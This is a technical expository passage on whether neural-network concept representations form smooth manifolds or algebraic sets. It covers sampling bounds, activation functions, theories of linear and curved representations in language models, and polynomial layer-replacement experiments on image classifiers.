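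The idea of a manifold can still be useful for images despite the missing derivatives. Donoho and Grimes gave 100 pictures of a disk, each 64 by 64 pixels, to Isomap, an algorithm that estimates distances along a manifold from chains of near neighbours. It recovered the layout of the disk's positions almost perfectly. Their explanation is that limited resolution acts like a slight blur, which makes all lengths finite while keeping their ratios nearly unchanged.

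### Occlusion and changes of dimension

A slight blur does not remove the corners that form in the path of images when something comes into view or disappears. Wakin and colleagues consider a white square that slides sideways until it leaves the frame. While the whole square is visible, two edges move. Once the leading edge has passed the border, only the trailing edge does. The path's velocity changes from the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length to just one of them, so the path turns abruptly by 45 degrees.

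The set of images of a rotating cube can have creases in more than one direction at once. The cube has three rotational degrees of freedom. From most viewpoints, three faces are visible and the set has three tangent directions. When the camera looks straight at one face, tilting the cube forward reveals a different face from tilting it back, and turning it left reveals a different face from turning it right. Each of these two rotations therefore has two tangent directions, one for each way of turning. Rotation in the plane of the picture adds one more, for a total of five. Wakin and colleagues count four when exactly two faces are visible. The set still has intrinsic dimension 3 at these creases.

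The dimension can also drop. Once the sliding square has left the frame, every further position gives the same blank picture, so a whole range of the latent variable maps to one point. Similarly, a dog's tail adds a dimension to the set of images of the dog only when the tail is visible.

The derivative can also lose rank where the manifold is smooth, if the coordinates are poor there, as longitude is near the North Pole. Wakin and colleagues study a family of ellipses with two variables for position, two for the lengths of the axes and one for rotation. When the axes are equal, the ellipse is a circle, rotating it has no effect, and the derivative loses rank. But centred ellipses correspond exactly to symmetric 2 × 2 matrices with positive eigenvalues, which form a smooth three-dimensional manifold that includes the circles. The loss of rank therefore comes from using rotation and axis lengths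 as coordinates.

### Text has no small changes

A prompt cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of up to ten tokens. Each prompt produces at most ten activations at a layer, one per token, so the set of reachable activations is finite. If prompt length is unlimited, the set can be infinite, but it is still countable, and a curve has uncountably many points. Strictly speaking, then, no concept in text has a concept set that is a curve or a surface.

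Digital images are finite in the same strict sense, since each pixel usually takes one of 256 values, but the gaps between them are smaller. Changing one pixel by one step hardly affects an image, whereas changing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

What people mean by a smooth manifold in a language model must therefore be something else, and there are at least three possibilities.

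One view is that a smooth surface passes through or near the points. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) supposes that at each layer, all activations a model can produce lie on one compact, connected, smooth manifold of much lower dimension than the space around it. He then gives this manifold local coordinates with a full-rank derivative, but these follow from the hypothesis, which he does not derive from how the network works. Prompts of bounded length produce only finitely many points, so the hypothesis constrains them only if one also limits how sharply the manifold may bend. The hypothesis includes the token embeddings, although he reports that Robinson and colleagues rejected a manifold structure for those in statistical tests.

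Another possible meaning is that the text describes a continuous quantity. A prompt can give a temperature as 20 degrees, 20.1 degrees or 20.14 degrees, and between any two temperatures there is always another that a longer prompt could give. But the activation need not vary smoothly with the temperature. Going from 19.99 to 20.00 changes the temperature by only 0.01 degrees but changes every digit. The architecture doesn't force a network to give these two prompts similar activations, so a network that does has learned to.

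The manifold can also be defined as the set of activations for which the rest of the network gives sensible outputs, whether or not any prompt produces them. The finite number of prompts is then no objection to it. The later layers accept any vector of the right length, so a researcher can insert a point between the activations for two prompts and check whether the output is a sensible intermediate. Goodfire's model of the car in the valley passed a test of this kind.

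### The circle after one ReLU layer

Even perfectly smooth inputs can lose their smoothness in the network. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone. Apply it to both coordinates of the unit circle:

(cos t, sin t) → (max(0, cos t), max(0, sin t)).

| Quarter of the circle | Signs of the coordinates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to π/2 | both positive | the same arc |
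| t from π/2 to π | first negative | segment from (0, 1) to the origin |
| t from π to 3π/2 | both negative | the origin |
| t from 3π/2 to 2π | second negative | segment from the origin to (1, 0) |

The result is the outline of a quarter of a disk, with right-angled corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). ReLU breaks all three conditions. It has no derivative where a coordinate is zero, it maps a quarter of the circle to one point, and its derivative on that quarter is the zero matrix.

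ReLU can also change the dimension. It maps a solid disk of radius 1 centred at (−0.5, 0) to a curved region of height at most about 0.87, plus a line segment on the vertical axis from about 0.87 to 1. The segment comes from the top of the disk, where the first coordinate is negative and ReLU sets it to zero.

In a real network the corners are usually much less sharp, because thousands of units contribute to the motion. If 500 units contribute equally to an activation's velocity and one more switches on at the same rate, the path turns by about 2.6 degrees. A series of many such corners can look like a smooth curve when measured coarsely. The corners remain sharp in a ReLU layer with only a handful of active units.

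### Semialgebraic sets

ReLU does preserve a weaker kind of structure, in that it maps semialgebraic sets to semialgebraic sets. A set is semialgebraic if it can be described by a finite number of polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and" and "or". The graph of ReLU is semialgebraic because it consists of the points with y = x and x ≥ 0, together with the points with y = 0 and x ≤ 0.

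Suppose the inputs form a semialgebraic set S, and a layer computes y = ReLU(Wx + b). The pairs (x, y) with x in S also form a semialgebraic set, because polynomial equations and inequalities of degree 1 describe the layer. Projecting this set onto the y coordinates gives the layer's set of outputs. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem states that the projection of a semialgebraic set is semialgebraic, so the set of outputs is too. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that a ReLU network maps semialgebraic sets to semialgebraic sets.

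But a ReLU layer need not send algebraic sets to algebraic sets. It can map the unit circle, which is algebraic, to the outline of a quarter-disk, which is not. As in the argument about the sine wave, any polynomial that vanishes on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) vanishes on the entire vertical axis. The smallest algebraic set containing the outline is therefore the full circle with both axes. Its equation, xy(x² + y² − 1) = 0, has degree 4, twice that of the circle, and also holds at many points that the layer never produces. Even a layer without ReLU can produce a non-algebraic set, since projecting the circle onto the horizontal axis gives the interval from −1 to 1, which cannot be described without inequalities.

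Every semialgebraic set can be cut into finitely many smooth pieces, so a ReLU network always maps a semialgebraic set of inputs to a stratified space. Calling that space a smooth manifold or an algebraic set is an additional claim.

### Smooth networks

GELU, an activation function used in many transformers, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. It looks like a rounded ReLU and has derivatives of every order. The softmax function in attention layers is also smooth, so a network built only from such parts is a smooth map. The Tarski–Seidenberg guarantee no longer applies, because GELU and softmax involve exponentials, but later theorems in the same tradition show that sets built with these functions still have finitely many smooth pieces. Some modern designs are not even continuous. In a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of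 many sub-networks, the activation can jump when the chosen sub-networks change.

A smooth network satisfies only one condition. GELU is smooth, but it falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises again, so it gives the same output for pairs of negative inputs, such as −0.5 and about −1.05. Its derivative is also zero at the minimum.

GELU formally preserves the circle better than ReLU does, since it maps the circle to a smooth closed curve without crossings. The quarter that ReLU sends to the origin becomes an arc that fits in a square of side 0.17. But in the middle of that arc, the activation moves at a fiftieth of its original speed, and the radius of curvature is about 0.001. The reach falls from 1 to about 0.001, so with finite data the bend looks like a corner.

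### Merging and flattening

A layer that outputs fewer numbers than it takes in must merge some inputs, but it can still keep all the inputs that belong to the concept distinct. For a compact smooth manifold of dimension m, almost every linear map to a space of 2m + 1 or more dimensions is injective on the manifold and keeps the derivative at full rank. Three dimensions are therefore enough for a closed curve, and 21 are enough for a set with ten latent variables, far fewer than most layers have. However, training does not choose maps at random, so it can produce one of the exceptions. For example, training a network to label dogs may lead it to merge different views of a dog.

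Many networks also add each layer's output to its input, computing x + r(x). If r never changes by more than L times the change in x, with L below 1, then the outputs for two inputs differ by at least (1 − L) times the difference between the inputs. Such a layer cannot map two different inputs to the same output or shrink any direction to zero. Trained networks need not satisfy this limit on r.

Measurements can miss a direction that a network has shrunk but not eliminated. If the network shrinks the effect of a latent variable to 0.001 while other variation has size 0.01, the derivative still has full rank, but the set will appear to have one fewer dimension when measured.

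### Enough examples, little enough noise

Even if the concept set is a smooth manifold, researchers see only samples from it. If the set is algebraic with a known degree, samples from a small patch can determine the rest, under the non-degeneracy condition of the previous section. For a general smooth manifold, the samples have to cover the whole manifold.

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2008), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, give a standard sampling bound in terms of the reach, τ. If every point of the manifold is within ε/2 of a sample, and ε is less than √(3/5) τ, then the union of the balls of radius ε around the samples has the same number of pieces and the same holes as the manifold. The guarantee therefore requires every point of the manifold to be within about 0.39τ of a sample. For the blurred edge, this means sampling positions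 no more than about one blur width apart. At a blur of one pixel, that takes over 200 positions for a single direction of movement.

Random samples need to be more numerous, because some regions get few by chance. Niyogi and colleagues have a formula for this case too, for points drawn uniformly from the manifold and ε below τ/2. Applied to a sphere of radius 1, with ε close to that limit and a 95% chance of success, it gives these numbers:

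| Intrinsic dimension | Random samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 (circle) | 175 |
| 2 (ordinary sphere) | 2,600 |
| 5 | 3.6 million |
| 10 | 290 billion |

These samples are enough but may be more than necessary. The number required still grows with dimension, because the number of small balls needed to cover a manifold rises exponentially with its dimension. Tracing the complete shape of a concept may be possible when it has one or two latent variables, but it is hopeless for "all dogs" without further assumptions.

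Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues (2022) improved the constant in *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy*. Without noise, the samples suffice if every point of the manifold is within (2 − √2)τ, or about 0.59τ, of one of them and the radius of the balls can be chosen freely. The improvement matters for the days of the week, because seven evenly spaced points on a circle leave some of it 0.445 radii from the nearest point, too far for the older bound but close enough for the newer one. If the days' average activations lie exactly on a circle, seven of them are just about enough to recover its one hole.

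Noise makes the condition stricter. Suppose every sample lies within some distance of the manifold, and every point of the manifold lies within the same distance of a sample. That distance must be less than (3 − √8)τ, or about 0.17τ. Attali and colleagues prove that this constant is the best possible by constructing, for larger distances, a manifold and samples for which no choice of radius gives the right answer.

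In high dimensions, this allows very little noise per coordinate. If each of 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ, a typical sample is 64σ from the manifold (64 is the square root of 4,096). With a reach of 1, σ must stay below about 0.0027. In a language model, the variation caused by the rest of the text can also be larger than the concept's own effect. Researchers therefore often average over many prompts or project onto a few directions before they look for a shape, but the shape they find may exist only in the averages or the projection.

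All of these theorems also assume the reach is known, but a finite sample cannot determine it. For example, seven points on a circle also lie on a curve that wriggles between them and has a much smaller reach. A set with corners, such as the quarter-disk outline, has zero reach because points just inside a corner can be equally close to both sides. No number of samples satisfies the bounds for such a set.

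| Requirement | Common violation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The latent variables are continuous | Text; variables with few values | Isolated points, with a surface at best near them |
| The input changes smoothly with them | Sharp edges in images | No tangents; after blurring, a very small reach |
| Every latent variable always has an effect | Occlusion; objects leaving the frame | Creases, or a drop in dimension |
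| The network is smooth | ReLU; mixture-of-experts layers | Corners, or jumps |
| The network does not merge distinct inputs | Negative values under ReLU; invariance to only some changes | Crossings, or collapse of part of the set |
| The derivative has full rank | The minimum of GELU; directions the network ignores | Cusps, or a lost dimension |
| Samples are dense relative to the reach | Many latent variables; few examples | Holes and separate pieces go undetected |
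| Noise is well below the reach | Variation in the rest of the input | Holes fill in and nearby parts merge |

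## Theory: why training produces straight or curved representations

The previous section's conditions apply to networks with any weights. Training selects the weights, and several groups have tried to work out which representation shapes it favours. Most of their arguments start at the output of a language model, where the training objective acts directly on the activations.

### What the training objective leaves open

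A language model stores an output vector g(y) for each token y. If h is the last layer's activation, the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(h·g(y)). Training depends on h and g only through these probabilities. Park and colleagues point out that the probabilities stay the same if every output vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix and every activation by the inverse transpose of that matrix. Two models can therefore make identical predictions even if two directions are perpendicular in one and nearly parallel in the other.

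Such a change takes lines to lines and algebraic sets to algebraic sets of the same degree, but it can squash a circle into a thin ellipse with a small reach. The predictions can therefore determine whether a concept's representation is straight at the last layer, but not how sharply a curved one bends. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of theory about language models, reports a related "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them.

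Park and colleagues define the geometry with an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary separately, such as a word's language and its gender. They estimate this inner product from the output vectors, assuming that knowing the language of a random vocabulary word gives little information about its gender.

Their main theorems assume that g("queen") − g("king"), g("woman") − g("man") and all similar differences are parallel to one vector v. In that case, h·v determines the log-odds of the female word in every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues found such common directions for various concepts in LLaMA-2, but the theorems do not explain why the differences should be parallel.

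### Straight directions from two-valued concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations of why representations become linear. In the paper's simplified model of language, every token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some of them and leaves the others open. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open.

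The first explanation assumes that in all contexts that leave gender open, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal the log-odds of "woman" against "man". This holds if gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the right probabilities. The two log-odds are h·(g("queen") − g("king")) and h·(g("woman") − g("man")), so the two difference vectors have the same dot product with h in every such context. They are therefore equal except in directions perpendicular to every such h.

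The second explanation uses contexts that fix gender, where the wrong word should have probability zero. An exponential is never zero, so training can always lower the loss by making the difference vector Δ longer. If w₁ is the activation for a female context and w₀ for a male one, the relevant part of the loss is

exp(−Δ·w₁) + exp(Δ·w₀).

Many vectors bring this close to zero, but gradient descent approaches a particular direction, a tendency called implicit bias. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) explains that the objective and the algorithm produce such a bias without an explicit penalty. Here the direction is the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin, and it is the same for every pair of words and every starting value of Δ.

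For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (0, −1). If Δ starts at (3, 0) and descends continuously, it equals (ln(t + e³), ln(t + 1)) at time t. A second vector that starts at (0, 3) follows the mirror image of this path. The two vectors are 90 degrees apart at first, about 20 degrees apart at t = 10 and 0.16 degrees apart at t = 1,000. Both give the right word the higher probability in both contexts as soon as training starts, so all the alignment happens after the model has stopped making mistakes.

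Jiang and colleagues prove this for an isolated part of the training problem. One theorem assumes the activations are fixed. In another, the activations are also trained, but as free vectors that start out perpendicular and equal in length, whereas a real model computes them through many layers.

In simulations, the result held under weaker conditions than the theorems require. Jiang and colleagues trained models on three to seven concepts with random dependencies, and the average cosine between output differences for the same concept was still between 0.97 and 1.00, so the concepts did not need to be independent. In LLaMA-2, they compared the average change in activation between sentences in two languages with output directions for 27 concepts. The matching concepts aligned better than the others, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

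This theory explains why many pairs of words differ along the same direction. It cannot predict a curve, because a concept with two values provides only two points to join.

### Categories as corners

Many concepts have more than two values. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues represent each value, such as "mammal" or "bird", by a vector, and the whole concept by the polytope with these vectors as corners. According to their poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, k values form a simplex of dimension k − 1 (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can produce every probability distribution over them.

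The formula for the probabilities shows why this needs so many dimensions. Suppose the output vectors for the seven days lay on a circle in a plane, in calendar order. The product h·g(y) would then rise and fall once around the circle. A model could make any one day the most likely, but it could not make Monday and Thursday both more likely than every other day, because the days between them on one side of the circle or the other would be at least as likely as one of the two.

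Park, Choe and colleagues used Gemma and LLaMA-3 to estimate vectors for over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They also predict that certain differences between levels of the hierarchy are perpendicular, and their slides compare the cosines in Gemma-2B with those for shuffled vectors. But a LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, reports that random collections of words form simplices too, and that random, untrained output vectors show the same perpendicularity after the method's rescaling. The objection about simplices is decisive because any k points in general position form a simplex if the space has at least k − 1 dimensions, so finding one is no evidence of what training has done.

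### Distances along a curve

A simplex does not capture the order of years or hues. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) account for order by treating a concept as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If the set of values is also compact, its representation has the same topology, so years form a curve with two ends and hues form a loop. These assumptions still allow the curve or loop to have corners.

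The second hypothesis is that the representations of nearby values a distance d apart have cosine similarity g(d²), where g is smooth and decreasing at zero. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Since g(0) = 1, values a short distance d apart have representations about d√(−2g′(0)) apart. Adding up many short steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, however the curve bends.

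Modell and colleagues suggest that bending a representation lets the next layer, which starts by taking weighted sums, compute more functions. If a year z is represented along a straight segment, a weighted sum can only compute a + bz, which never peaks in the middle. From the curve (z, z²), it can also compute −(z − 1985)², which picks out the 1980s. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found that weighted sums of Llama 2-7b's activations for songs, books and films approximately separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. This is a reason a curve would be useful, but it does not show that gradient descent finds one.

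Modell and colleagues tested their hypotheses on OpenAI text embeddings of colours and dates, and on GPT-2 small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999. The order of the years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. The distances did not fit at first because recent years were too far apart, so the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The distances between years in the activations then had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances on this scale. The corresponding correlation for dates on a circular calendar was 0.97, and the support for colours was weak.

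The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because one can make any curve fit by redefining the distances, and the researchers chose this definition after a simpler one failed. It is still some evidence, since the new formula is simple and has a plausible interpretation. For the text embeddings, they also had to keep only the first few principal components, and the discarded ones often had a clear structure of their own.

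### Seven days and a circulant matrix

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use the statistics of text to derive the dependence on distance. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that training finds the eigenvectors of a matrix M with the largest eigenvalues and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each entry of M measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues assume that for words such as months or years, each entry depends only on the distance between the two words' values.

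For the days of the week, suppose the matrix entry is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for days one apart, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. (These numbers are invented.) Distance is cyclic, so Sunday and Monday are one apart. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant.

Number the days j = 0 to 6 and multiply the matrix by the vector with entries cos(2πkj/7). The two days at distance s from day j contribute their common matrix entry times

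cos(2πk(j + s)/7) + cos(2πk(j − s)/7) = 2 cos(2πks/7) cos(2πkj/7).

Every contribution is a multiple of cos(2πkj/7), so the vector is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is

λₖ = 1 + 1.2 cos(2πk/7) + 0.6 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7).

For each k = 1, 2 and 3, the cosine and sine vectors have the same eigenvalue λₖ, and together they place the seven days on a circle of radius √(2λₖ/7).

| k | Eigenvalue | Radius of circle | Share of variation between days |
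|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 3.00 | none | 0% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 12% |

The constant eigenvector gives every day the same coordinate. The next pair of eigenvectors puts day j at 0.64 (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), so the days lie on a circle in calendar order, like the circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models. This pair comes next because similarity falls steadily as days get further apart. If days three apart were much more similar than days one apart, a higher-frequency pair could take its place, and the circle would show the days in a different order.

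The seven days can form both a circle and a simplex. They are the corners of a simplex in the six dimensions spanned by the three pairs. If every two different days were equally similar, the three eigenvalues would be equal, the simplex would be regular, and no circle would stand out. Calendar order stretches the simplex along the first pair, which makes the circle stand out.

### Smooth, algebraic or neither

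Karkada and colleagues find that M falls off roughly exponentially with distance for months and years. The coordinates are again waves, and the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. The first two principal components therefore show a circle or an open arc, and further components add smaller ripples.

This has consequences for the question of smooth and polynomial shapes. If an embedding keeps only the first few pairs of waves for a cyclic concept, the curve is smooth and is also an algebraic set of degree 2. The first pair satisfies the equation of a circle, and identities such as

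cos nθ = cos θ cos (n − 1)θ − sin θ sin (n − 1)θ

give each later pair as a quadratic function of earlier ones. For years, which have two ends, Karkada and colleagues show that the frequencies are not whole-number multiples of one another. If two frequencies have an irrational ratio, the path traced by those two coordinates would come arbitrarily close to every point of a rectangle if it continued forever. The only polynomial that vanishes on even a short piece of it is zero. The theory can thus predict a smooth curve that has no exact polynomial description.

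Even the curve's smoothness depends on leaving out the fastest waves. If M falls off as exp(−Δ/σ) and the embedding keeps every wave, two nearby values are √(2 − 2exp(−Δ/σ)) apart, which is about √(2Δ/σ). In the limit of ever finer values, the curve is therefore as rough as the path of the moving edge. The square root also contradicts the second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues, under which distance is proportional to Δ. Words for years are at least a whole year apart, so they cannot be used to test which is right at small distances. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the strict definition of a manifold a working assumption in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and leave open whether real representations satisfy it.

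Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted curves agree well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations in large language models. They also explain why a linear probe can read the year from such a rippled curve. The probe adds up waves to approximate a straight ramp, as a Fourier series does, and its error falls as it uses more waves.

In their most informative experiment, the researchers deleted every entry of M that pairs two months. M covered 25,000 words, and the embeddings had 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not. The circle therefore does not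 depend on exact symmetry among the twelve months' own counts.

The derivation applies to models that give each word one vector. Activations in a language model also depend on context, so for them the theory is supported by observed agreement rather than proof. Real statistics also break the symmetry, for example if weekends appear in different kinds of text from weekdays. Hierarchies need a separate explanation, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also attributes their geometry to how often words appear together.

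### Collapse to a point

Training a classifier may remove latent variables that don't affect the label. *For Manifold Learning, Deep Neural Networks can be Locality Sensitive Hash Functions* (Dikkala, Kaplun and Panigrahy, 2021) studies inputs from many manifolds. One latent vector, γ, identifies the manifold, and another, θ, gives the position on it. The label depends only on γ. For a dog, γ might stand for a standard picture of the animal and θ for its pose, background and lighting.

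They prove that a suitably trained network computes a representation that depends almost entirely on γ. Within a manifold, the average squared distance from the mean activation is at most ε. Between two manifolds, the average squared distance is at least ρε, where ρ is at least of order 1/ε. As ε shrinks, each manifold therefore contracts towards a point, while the points stay apart. This resembles locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar items in the same bucket. The result also holds for most new manifolds from the same family, so the network can learn a new class from one example.

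Regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, helps explain this. Variation with θ makes the predictions worse unless the final classifier ignores it, in which case it requires larger weights without improving any prediction.

The proof covers a three-layer network with a random, untrained first layer and no nonlinearity between the other two. All manifolds must share the same analytic generating functions and be well separated, and a well-behaved analytic function must recover γ from the input. These conditions again exclude sharp images of moving objects. In experiments on synthetic data, Dikkala and colleagues found that representations of inputs from the same manifold were almost zero distance apart. The effect was weaker for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

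Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described a more extreme effect, which they named neural collapse, in image classifiers that continue training after they stop making errors on the training images. At the last layer, the activations of each class move towards their mean, and the class means approach the corners of a regular simplex. With K classes, the directions from the centre to any two corners have cosine −1/(K − 1), so with ten classes they are about 96 degrees apart. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes later work that extends this to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification with soft labels.

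Neural collapse describes how the last layer represents training inputs late in training. The representations of new images can scatter more widely. A language model cannot reach zero training error as an image classifier can, because different words can follow the same context.

Complete collapse maps every example of a class to a single point, which satisfies all the simple-shape assumptions. A point is a smooth manifold of dimension 0 with infinite reach. It is also an algebraic set of degree 1, defined by equations that set each coordinate to a constant. These equations give the location of the class but no information about how one dog differs from another.

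Partial collapse is more misleading. Suppose a class set consists of two crossing lines of length about 1, and the network shrinks it to a thousandth of its size. The set is still not a manifold, because the lines still cross, but the equations for a single point fit it with a mean squared error of about one millionth, which is within most tolerances. In layer-replacement experiments, which fit polynomials to the classes at each layer, a class that needs few polynomials in a late layer may just be small. A useful test has to measure errors relative to the size of the class set.

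### When to expect each shape

At the last layer, the log-odds of any token y against a fixed reference token y₀ are h·(g(y) − g(y₀)), where h is the activation and g(y) is the output vector for y. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) span the activation space, the log-odds determine h. As a latent variable z changes, h therefore traces the same path as the list of log-odds, up to an invertible affine map. This calculation applies whether the representation is a direction, a curve or a set of points.

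If z has no effect on the prediction, h stays at one point as z varies. A dog-breed classifier that has learned the correct probabilities should therefore lose information about which direction the dog faces, while a network trained to predict that direction has to keep it.

Suppose the model predicts a number y with probabilities proportional to exp(−(y − z)²/2s²), a bell curve of fixed width s around z. The log-odds of y against y₀ are z(y − y₀)/s² plus a term that doesn't depend on z, so h moves along a straight line as z varies, even though z is continuous. If s changes with z, for example because the model's predictions are more precise for recent years, that extra term also varies, in proportion to 1/s², and the path usually bends.

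If a cyclic quantity z gives each outcome y a probability proportional to exp(κ cos(y − z)), where κ sets how concentrated the probabilities are, the log-odds are weighted sums of cos z and sin z. The path traced as z varies is then a circle or an ellipse. A two-valued concept can give a single direction if it shifts the log-odds by the same amounts regardless of the rest of the context.

All of this assumes correct probabilities and applies only to the last layer. Earlier layers can keep a variable that the final prediction does not use, or bend a path that later layers straighten. The arguments for these layers are weaker. Word statistics predict curved representations of ordered and cyclic concepts, and the usefulness of weighted sums is a reason to keep them curved.

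## Layer-replacement experiments: fitting polynomials to image classes

The theory so far predicts which shapes training should produce. One way to test this on a trained network is to fit polynomials to the activations at some layer, replace all later layers with those polynomials, and see whether the network still works. Pelleriti, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Latent Manifolds in Neural Networks via Vanishing Ideals* with ResNets, image classifiers whose blocks of layers add their output to their input. They used two standard collections of small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes with 500 each.

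### Building the polynomial layer

Suppose the activations of one class lie on a circle of radius 1 and those of another on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. No straight line separates the two classes. But the polynomials p = x² + y² − 1 and q = x² + y² − 4 each vanish on one class, so the pair (|p|, |q|) is (0, 3) on the first circle and (3, 0) on the second. A linear classifier can separate those two points.

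Pelleriti and colleagues apply this idea to real activations in six steps:

1. Cut a trained ResNet after some layer, discard the rest, and record the activations of the training images at the cut.
2. Reduce each activation to 128 numbers with principal component analysis. A rescaling based on the function tanh also squeezes the features into a bounded range.
3. For each class, search for polynomials of degree at most 5 that are zero on the class's activations, up to a tolerance of 0.1.
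4. Discard some of these polynomials, which also reduces the number of monomials to compute.
5. Feed the absolute values of the remaining polynomials, from all classes together, to a linear classifier.
6. Retrain the polynomials' coefficients and the classifier's weights together, so as to label the training images correctly. The layers before the cut stay as they were.

They call the result a VI-Net, after "vanishing ideal", the algebraic term for the set of all polynomials that vanish on given points.

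The search in step 3 works upwards by degree. It keeps a list of monomials that starts with only the constant 1. For each coordinate in turn, it tries to match the coordinate's values on the examples with a weighted sum of the listed monomials. If the match is within the tolerance, the coordinate minus the weighted sum is a vanishing polynomial. Otherwise, the search adds the coordinate to the list. It then does the same with products of two listed coordinates, then three, until it has no candidates left or reaches the maximum degree. *Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025) gives the general form of the result, in which each polynomial is one new monomial minus a weighted sum of listed ones.

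Fitting the polynomials is slow on large samples. *Approximate Vanishing Ideal Computations at Scale* (2022) reports that the training time of earlier algorithms for this grew at least with the cube of the number of examples, so training on twice as many examples took at least eight times as long. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore fit the polynomials to random subsets of each class.

### How much accuracy survives

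| Layers kept | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Parameters | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30% | 88.62% | 1.86 million | 71.94% | 3.52 million |
| About 50% | 92.66% | 2.84 million | 74.03% | 5.88 million |
| About 80% | 92.92% | 4.35 million | 74.66% | 14.60 million |
| All but the last | 93.02% | 9.20 million | 74.78% | 19.32 million |
| Full ResNet | 92.89% | 11.24 million | 74.75% | 20.35 million |

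The full network is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network with about half the layers has a quarter of the parameters and loses 0.23 percentage points of accuracy, or 23 of the 10,000 test images. The smallest CIFAR-100 network loses 2.81 points. The shortened networks are mostly faster. The half-length CIFAR-10 network processed about 79,000 images per second on average, against 67,000 for the full one, though both figures varied by well over 10,000 between runs.

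Pelleriti and colleagues compared the VI-Net with two controls on CIFAR-100, cutting the network at the same layers. The first control puts only a linear classifier after the cut. Its accuracy falls sharply as more layers are removed, so the classes are not linearly separable at those depths, and the polynomial layer does something a linear one cannot. The second control uses a polynomial layer with random monomials, keeping the number of monomials and the shape of the coefficient matrix the same. The VI-Net generally does better than this control, but the gap is small when the cut falls at the start of the residual blocks. Pelleriti and colleagues say this is probably because the search produces more monomials there.

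The second control is more informative because it suggests that the choice of monomials matters, but the strength of this evidence depends on how the random monomials were drawn. Of the roughly 321 million monomials of degree at most 5 in 128 variables, 96% have degree exactly 5. A uniform draw would consist almost entirely of products of five coordinates, which are tiny when the coordinates are well below 1. The VI-Net could then outperform the control because its monomials have lower degree, even if its polynomials don't describe the classes. Neither control tests whether an ordinary trained nonlinear layer of the same size would do as well as the VI-Net.

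### Separating classes and describing them

These accuracies show that a polynomial layer can separate the classes using activations from halfway through the network. This separability does not imply that each class lies on an algebraic set, nor does it follow from that.

Suppose one class fills the disk of radius 1 around the origin and another fills the ring between radii 2 and 3. The polynomial x² + y² separates them perfectly, since it is at most 1 on the first class and at least 4 on the second. But both classes are two-dimensional regions of the plane, so only the zero polynomial vanishes on either. Now suppose the two classes are the upper and lower halves of one circle. Both lie on an algebraic set, but they satisfy the same polynomial equations, so vanishing polynomials cannot distinguish them.

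The retraining in step 6 makes it even harder to infer shape. Its objective rewards correct labels and does not require each polynomial to stay near zero on its own class. For example, if one class is at x = 1 and another at x = 3, the polynomial x − 1 is zero on the first class. Retraining might change it to x + 4, which equals 5 on the first class and 7 on the second. A threshold at 6 still separates the classes, but the polynomial is not zero on either class.

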